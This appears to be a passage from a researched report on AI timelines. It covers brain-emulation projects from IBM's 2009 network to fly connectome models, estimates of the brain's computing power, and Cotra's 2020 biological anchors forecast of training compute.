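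Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two suggested that it might at first also need proteins, at level 8 or 9. These answers all assume that details below some level of the brain don't matter, just as a programmer can ignore the exact voltages inside a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if no such level exists, emulation may be impossible.

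Sandberg and Bostrom's "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) concluded that if modelling the brain's electrophysiology (level 5 on its scale of detail) is enough, human emulations "should be possible before mid-century", and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. These dates are forecasts about computing hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress in brain scanning harder to predict, because few people worked on it and it had little commercial use.

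Computing prices have since fallen at a rate between the two projected trends. At 2025 prices, $1 million bought about 500 Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, which together reach 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a twentieth of the level 4 requirement, so the 2019 date was too early. The slower trend gave a date of 2023 for a budget of $1 billion, and the American supercomputer Frontier reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022 for about $600 million.

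### A cat-sized network and a ten-year promise

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced "unprecedented advances in large-scale cortical simulation" in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*. His team had simulated a network of 1.6 billion neurons, running hundreds of times slower than real time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explained that the comparison with a cat referred to the number of neurons and synapses. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, which is awarded for supercomputing, not for working like a cat's brain.

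Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to object to the company's announcement of a cat brain simulation. He called the announcement a "mass deception of the public" and said the simulation did not even reach the level of an ant's brain, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009). IBM's model treated each neuron as a single point without branches and used very simple synapses. Markram was right that the network did nothing a cat does, but IBM's claim about its size was accurate, so "hoax" was too strong.

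Markram himself had made a bolder claim that year. Scientific American quotes him as saying of a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", which meant by 2019.

The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to December 2024. Its researchers modelled the branches of each neuron and the ion channels in its membrane. Their most important late model covers part of a rat's cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the team had no complete map of the real connections, so they placed synapses where simulated branches came close together, then removed many of them to match measured densities. The model reproduced some activity recorded in living animals, including responses to whisker movements, but it did not control a body or behave like a rat.

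Markram also launched the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, mostly from the European Union. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and he lost control of it the next year. The project produced a detailed brain atlas, an online research platform called EBRAINS, two brain-inspired computer systems, and models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons treat epilepsy. It did not produce a working simulation of a human brain, so Markram's forecast failed. But the project had moved away from that goal years earlier, so its record doesn't show what €600 million spent on simulation alone would have achieved.

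Other teams have since matched the brain's neuron count. In 2023 Lu and colleagues described a network of 86 billion simple neurons that ran at least 65 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly regions connect, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people rating pictures. Its signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, but the team had tuned the model on scans from the same task, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues class simulations of this size as feasibility studies, which show mainly that a computer can run them.

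### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating a brain. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. An ordinary computer has enough power to simulate them, but researchers have not yet managed to copy the worm. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, after about 15 years' work. They combined images from five worms and traced the neurons largely by hand, finding about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. People have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*.

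The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how the effect changes with experience. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour with a fine glass tube, researchers have to cut open and immobilise the worm, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Many of the worm's neurons also send smoothly varying signals rather than spikes, so modellers cannot assume they work like better-studied neurons in other animals.

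Worm neurons also send signals that the wiring diagram does not show. They release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells the releasing neuron does not touch. Randi and colleagues tested this in 2023 by activating neurons one at a time with light and measuring how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

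OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that makes basic crawling movements. Its neurons drive its body, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. Its worm uses 136 simulated neurons to sense a chemical and zigzag towards it. The researchers checked their electrical models of neurons against recordings from only five real ones, and adjusted the synapse strengths until the whole network's activity looked realistic.

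Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Errors fell as they added data, and at that rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In December 2025 Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, said that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

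### The fly connectome

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but models of its brain have recently progressed faster. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain. Software had traced the neurons, and people had spent about 33 person-years correcting the results.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this diagram into a simulation. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the first neuron excites or inhibits the second depending on which chemical it is predicted to release. The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and used the same value across the whole brain. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts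 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The team then predicted which neurons would respond to other tastes or to touching the antennae, and what silencing particular cells would do. The predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. This is good evidence that wiring alone explains much of how some circuits work. But the team mainly tested feeding and grooming circuits that biologists already understood well. The model also omits gap junctions and most slower chemical signalling, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

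In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model cannot form memories because its synapses never change. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the simulation with 91% "behavior accuracy", but this figure appears to be Shiu's score for circuit predictions, which does not measure how well the simulated fly moves.

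Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026) presented a connectome of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that within days people had connected it to video games, including *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, examined the demonstrations and found that most of those with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on one song, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other songs.

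### From a cubic millimetre to a mouse cortex

No comparable map exists for a mouse. The largest detailed dataset, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers recorded neurons in the living mouse and then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes, so they can compare a cell's connections with its activity. This is a dataset rather than a simulation. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of its axons.

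A team including the Allen Institute has simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, using detailed models of 9 million neurons, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. The published animation shows the cortex at rest. Without a connectome of the whole cortex, the team could not copy the connections of any particular mouse.

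### Computing or measurements?

The table compares the main simulations. For the worm and fly models, it lists hardware that can run a network of that size.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Blue Gene supercomputer, 147,456 processors | Patterns of activity, no behaviour |
| Blue Brain, 2024 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Blue Brain 5 supercomputer | Some activity of rat cortex |
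| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K supercomputer, 82,944 nodes | Signals for a reflex eye movement |
| Human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | Brain-scan signals during one task |
| OpenWorm, since 2011 | 302 | About 5,000 | Ordinary computer | Basic crawling |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 | Strengths fitted to recordings | Ordinary computer | Zigzagging towards a chemical |
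| Shiu's fly, 2024 | 127,400 | Over 50 million | One graphics processor | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | 139,255 | About 50 million | One graphics processor | Walking and grooming |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | Resting activity |

Simulating more neurons does not produce more behaviour. IBM's 2009 network had more than 10,000 times as many neurons as a fly. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had judged that modest computer clusters could already simulate a fly's brain, but the first model based on a whole adult fly connectome did not appear until 2024, because researchers first had to map the connections.

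Computing still limits simulations of larger brains, though often because of memory rather than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern graphics processor can provide. It also takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds. Engineers can link processors, but the processors must then exchange data very quickly. Simulating a human brain in detail and in real time would need one of the world's largest supercomputers.

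Mapping a mouse brain would also be expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. Better software has since made correction much cheaper. But even a perfect map of dead tissue would not directly show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with use.

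Modellers can fill these gaps by adjusting the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches recordings. But many different settings can produce the same activity, and these settings may give different results in a new situation. To tell them apart, researchers need to switch individual neurons on and off and measure the effects. This is practical in worms and flies, but in a mouse, the light used for this scatters too much to reach single cells deep in the brain.

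*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main barrier is experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". Its authors have an interest in this conclusion because they want funding for such experiments. But the case of the worm supports it, since computers have been powerful enough to simulate the worm for decades.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

These projects count against forecasts that expect a copy of the brain soon after the necessary hardware exists. They also weaken forecasts that rely on neuroscience to supply the software, as Bostrom's did in 1998. They are much weaker evidence on whether a computer of a certain speed could match human abilities with a different program. A network with 86 billion neurons but mostly guessed connections is a poor test of whether that many neurons are enough for human abilities.

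People who only want to match an animal's ability can train a network to do the task without measuring the animal's synapses. Vaxenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 with a simulated fly body, training an artificial neural network to imitate recorded movements and rewarding it for success. Their fly walks, flies, makes rapid turns in the air and steers through winding trenches, a wider range of movement than Eon's model has shown. It may produce these movements differently from a real fly, which would make it a failure as an emulation but not as a controller for a flying robot.

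The difficulty of measuring synapses does not limit training, though training has other requirements, such as examples or a way to score success. Neither this fly nor Eon's can court a mate or remember a smell. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that AI developed by other means might overtake brain emulation.

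## Measuring the brain's computing power

Forecasters can use the brain as a guide to how much computing human abilities require, even if they don't expect anyone to copy one. No instrument measures this directly. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the longer survey, describes four ways to estimate it. From these, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match human abilities. But the estimates he finds plausible differ by a factor of 10,000, and research since 2020 has not narrowed that range.

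### Modelling the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model how brain cells signal to one another. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore ignore much of the cell's chemistry. The total has three parts:

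total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

For standard signalling, Carlsmith starts from the basic synapse calculation, in which 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. He allows 1 FLOP per spike at the low end and 100 at the high end, partly to cover a model that needs about 40 FLOPs per spike because the spike's effect changes over 20 milliseconds. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

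The simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron many times a second, whether or not it fires. The amount of computation this takes depends heavily on which neuron model the programmer chooses.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
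|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Spiking model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, ignoring the neuron's shape | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary, so firing decisions also come to between 10^13 and 10^17.

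Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning rules would need. A rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side takes about three to five FLOP per update. Experts he consulted thought that a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method for artificial networks, would need roughly twice as much computation as one that doesn't learn. Either amount would fit within the range he had already allowed for synapses. Other signals, such as neuropeptides, are important to behaviour but mostly slower and less frequent, so Carlsmith expects them to add little computation. By one estimate, a neuron has to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptide.

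The most doubtful assumption is that simulating a synapse takes no computation between spikes. A model that had to update all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update could take several operations. The need for such frequent updates is hard to rule out, because learning may involve internal changes in a synapse between spikes.

### Scaling up from vision

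The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith multiplies Moravec's 10^9 calculations per second by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on how one compares the brain with the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting, and can signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which raises the estimate for the brain to between 10^16 and 10^20.

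Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that a program fully as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has about 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

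10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

The factor of 100 and the 1% share are guesses, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up". Other guesses give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The 1% share is the weaker guess, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and it isn't clear how to divide its capacity among these functions.

### Energy and communication

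The limit method relies on Landauer's principle from physics, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight.

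These figures limit the computing needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least as many bits as the matching computer would. It might not, because in theory a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the requirement is far below the limit. He thinks they are probably right, but he doesn't treat the limit as conclusive.

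The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts counted each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection, and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

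There is no particular reason to expect the brain to have the same balance between computing and communication as a supercomputer. The method also starts from a count of spikes at synapses, so it isn't an independent check on the mechanistic method. Christiano made a looser comparison with the V100, a graphics processor that costs about $10,000, and judged that the brain communicates no better than the chip. That would suggest the brain computes at 10^14 FLOP/s or less, at least a hundred times below AI Impacts' figure. Carlsmith did not check either calculation in detail.

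### How firm is 10^15?

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from the mechanistic method. Carlsmith treats the visual-cortex results as weak evidence that this range is not far too low.

He finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a model may not need every one. Evolution also had to modify earlier brains, within limits on energy and space, and could not start again with a better design. The same kind of count could also overstate what a computer chip can do.

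Carlsmith judges it "more likely than not" that 10^15 is enough, which means only a probability above 50%, so there could still be a large chance that it is too little. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general.

More data might not settle which details of the brain matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. Carlsmith reports that they found interesting patterns but could not properly describe how the chip processes information.

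### Imitating a single neuron

The strongest case for a much higher figure comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London looked for an artificial network that could imitate one neuron. They fed random spikes into a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict the model's voltage and output spikes to the nearest millisecond.

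They first tried to imitate a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit, meaning one unit between input and output, did this well. Imitating the detailed neuron took a network of seven layers with 128 units each. *In the Spotlight*, published by the group's research centre, ELSC, equates this to roughly 600 to 900 artificial neurons per biological neuron.

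Most of the extra difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current into the cell at synapses. The current through each one depends on the local voltage, so it also depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these currents from the model, one layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network needs far more computing than you would expect from its number of units. Carlsmith calculated that its first layer does 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications and as many additions every millisecond. The other six layers do another 3.4 million of each. This comes to about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. A program that skipped silent synapses would save work only in the first layer, so more than a third of the computation would remain.

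Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a network of this size can imitate the cell, but they did not rule out a smaller one, and they expected that a better search might find one. Their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated, so the computation needed to reproduce the same behaviour can vary greatly with the method. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in the responses of another detailed model neuron.

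Matching the brain's abilities may not require matching each neuron's exact output. In one large simulation, adding a single spike changed the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains keep working despite random shifts in when their neurons fire, so much of the exact timing is probably unimportant. Carlsmith also distinguishes the computing needed to predict a system from the computing the system can do, since predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can.

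Dendrites can also do useful processing without adding much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps another ten. If the inputs go first to ten branches, each with its own ten-FLOP decision, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120. This assumes that the model processes every input at every step. If it counts only the spikes that arrive, as in the basic synapse calculation, 100 extra FLOP every millisecond could make the total a hundred times larger.

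Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task. If one did, that would be powerful evidence for a high estimate. Without that evidence, their existing experiment is a reason to take figures above 10^17 more seriously, but not to replace 10^15 with 10^21.

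### New measurements since 2020

Recently published figures are consistent with the basic estimate, which multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired computer chips, uses 0.7 spikes per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues report averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in human recordings and cite a 2001 count of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, give or take 17%. Those figures give 8 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 for the neocortex alone, though the top firing rate is probably too high, given the brain's energy supply.

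Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) estimated how much information a synapse can hold by measuring dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. A spine's size reflects the strength of its synapse. They could distinguish 24 sizes, which can encode at most log2(24), or 4.59 bits, and their lower estimate was 4.1 bits. The amount varies between brain regions. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, the same group found only five sizes, or about 2 bits, in part of the dentate gyrus, a region involved in memory. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites experiments in which synapses switched between two strengths.

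These results affect estimates of the brain's memory more than its speed. At 4.1 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store about 50 to 500 terabytes. For speed, they mainly support Carlsmith's guess that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough. The figures are easy to misquote. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites a 2015 study for its figure of about 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse, but according to Carlsmith, that study reported 4.7 bits, or about 26 states.

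The newest work on dendrites suggests that human neurons are more complicated than the rat cell that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which a human neuron could produce about 25 independent electrical spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. It also describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a logical operation that a single simple artificial unit can't perform.

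In July 2026 Ido Aizenbud and colleagues published a larger comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*, they modelled 12 human and 12 rat neurons and ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each. They then tested how well a network with three layers of 128 units could imitate each cell, and it did worse on the human neurons. An earlier version, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), attributes this mainly to the human neurons' larger, more branched dendrites and to differences in their NMDA receptors.

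*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a news release about the study, says that human neurons can do more complex computations than those of "other mammals", but the study compared them only with rat neurons. The study doesn't give a new figure in FLOP/s. The test network was always the same size, so the results show which cells are harder to imitate, but not how much computing each one needs. This study and the 2021 one share several researchers, and both used simulated neurons, so tests on living cells by a different group would provide stronger evidence.

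Complex dendrites may exist to make communication more efficient rather than to add computing power. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares artificial networks with and without dendrites, keeping the amount of computing equal. For example, a layer of eight simple neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections, as does a layer of four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch. The study concludes that dendrites reduce the resources needed for communication. If that is their main benefit in the brain, a computer that communicates using fewer resources might not need to imitate them.

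One recent estimate is much higher than Carlsmith's. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.2 × 10^18 by a second method. The first calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each and by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, and thousands of times its usual rate. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The high figure therefore comes from choosing to measure peak capacity rather than from a discovery about the brain.

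### Seventy years of estimates

The chart arranges published estimates by date and size. Most come from Carlsmith's review of earlier work. The estimates use different units (bits, synaptic operations and FLOP), so differences of less than about a factor of ten mean little.

| Published | Below 10^13 | 10^13 to 10^15 | Above 10^15, up to 10^17 | Above 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1989 | von Neumann 1958: 10^11; Moravec 1978: 10^12 | Moravec 1988: 10^13 | Merkle 1989: 10^16 | |
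| 1990 to 1999 | Freitas 1996: 10^12 | Moravec 1998: 10^14 | Mead 1990: 10^16; Bostrom 1998: 10^17; Kurzweil 1999: 2 × 10^16 | |
| 2000 to 2009 | | Kurzweil 2005, from hearing: 10^14 | | Thagard 2002: 10^21; Kurzweil 2005, upper limit: 10^19; Tuszynski 2006: 10^21; IBM 2009: 10^18 |
| 2010 to 2019 | | Kurzweil 2012: 10^14; Tegmark 2017: 10^15; Drexler 2019: 10^15 | Sarpeshkar 2010: 6 × 10^16; Martins 2012: 5 × 10^16 | Markram 2012: 10^18; Dettmers 2015: 10^21 |
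| 2020 to 2026 | | Carlsmith 2020: 10^15 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* 2026: 10^16 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* 2025: about 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 |

The estimates have not converged. Those from the 1990s span five orders of magnitude, and those from the 2010s span seven. The median changed little, from 10^16 in the 1990s to 5 × 10^16 in the 2010s. Estimates rose before 1990 largely because people changed what they counted. Von Neumann multiplied 10^10 neurons by about 14 signals a second, while Merkle and the engineer Carver Mead counted signals at synapses. The philosopher Paul Thagard reached 10^21 by counting proteins, and the physicist Jack Tuszynski reached the same figure from microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Eric Drexler arrived at 10^15 by comparing the brain with AI systems that do similar tasks.

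Recent papers that agree with Carlsmith often do so because they rely on his estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, for example, adopts his figure of 10^15.

The formula for turning a gap into years shows how much this uncertainty matters. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude. If affordable computing power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the forecast dates for the two ends of the range are 4 ÷ 0.176, or about 23 years, apart. If higher spending and better algorithms raise the growth to threefold a year, the dates are 4 ÷ 0.477, or about eight years, apart. Replacing 10^15 with the 2 × 10^21 implied by the seven-layer network would delay the forecast date by about 36 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

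### Sufficient and necessary computing

A forecast that hardware will be powerful enough by a certain date depends on how much computing is sufficient, while a forecast that AI can't arrive before a certain date depends on how much is necessary. Carlsmith's methods are designed to estimate only the sufficient amount, since a better program than the brain's might need far less.

If the brain were very efficient, its computing power would be a closer guide to the minimum its tasks require. Christiano expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea.

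Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when computers would be "equivalent" to the brain, a word that doesn't distinguish between the two questions. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which can't be answered until someone says what the bricks have to do.

A forecast of when AI will match people depends on how much computing is needed by the programs that researchers can find. Carlsmith treats this as a separate requirement called "findability". Engineers may at first find only programs that need more computing than the brain to match human abilities, or they may find one that needs much less. To estimate what researchers could find, Cotra's 2020 forecast added the computing needed for training.

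## The 2020 biological anchors forecast tested against later data

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the most detailed attempt to turn estimates of the brain into a date for AI. She put a number on each step, from the brain's computing rate to the price of computer chips, so many of her numbers can be checked against later data. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*. The 2052 median now looks too late, mainly because developers improved training efficiency much faster than Cotra expected. Her estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs are still almost untested.

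### How much training a brain-sized model needs

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. According to Epoch AI, she treated computing as the main bottleneck, so she used the date when someone could afford the necessary training as a proxy for the date when transformative AI would arrive.

For most of her anchors, Cotra calculated the training compute as:

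training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person has in one second. For example, GPT-3's training text comes to about 100 billion subjective seconds at human reading speed. H is the horizon length, also in subjective seconds, and D is the number of data points the model must learn from.

Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, because human designs would probably be less efficient than the brain. She then estimated the number of parameters from the networks of the time, which performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. A model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. From these ranges she chose roughly 30 operations per parameter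 per second. Dividing F by this rate gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses.

Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, in proportion to that number raised to the power of about 0.8. She based this rule on existing networks. For a model of this size, it gives roughly one data point per parameter.

The horizon length is how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on what it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, whereas one that learns to manage a long project might have to wait months. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the sum is:

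10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 10^38 FLOP

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as answering customer-service calls. A call may last several minutes, but much of the skill is writing sensible English, which a model can practise one word at a time. But people can also spend months learning a complicated new skill, and evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. A model might need many long training episodes to acquire the same ability.

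Real training would mix short and long horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that fraction from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

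### The six anchors

Cotra split the neural-network calculation into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors. The figures below are Cotra's medians for training with 2020 methods. Summaries of the report sometimes give different figures. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, mentions five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Training FLOP | Weight |
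|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^27, raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Median horizon of 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Median horizon of 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Median horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
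| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also argued from companies' behaviour. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, and many companies could have paid for a far larger training run if they had expected it to produce transformative AI. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

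For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that performed 10^4 FLOP/s, like a tiny worm's. That gives 10^25 FLOP/s for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. Larger brains hardly affect the total, because all the people alive today perform only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The estimate omits the animals' environment, which a programmer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate. Cotra still expected the evolution anchor to be more than enough, because AI had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation.

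The genome anchor assumes that evolution only had to find a genome of about 750 million bytes that builds a brain capable of learning, rather than set the strength of each synapse. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact, and tested the idea with mice, whose genome is about the same size. If the genome anchor were right, a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain that learned new video games as well as a person should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. The neural-network calculation gave about $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn games this quickly, which favoured the higher figure.

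The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she thought clever training methods would shorten the year-long horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but perhaps not by a million.

### From operations to a year

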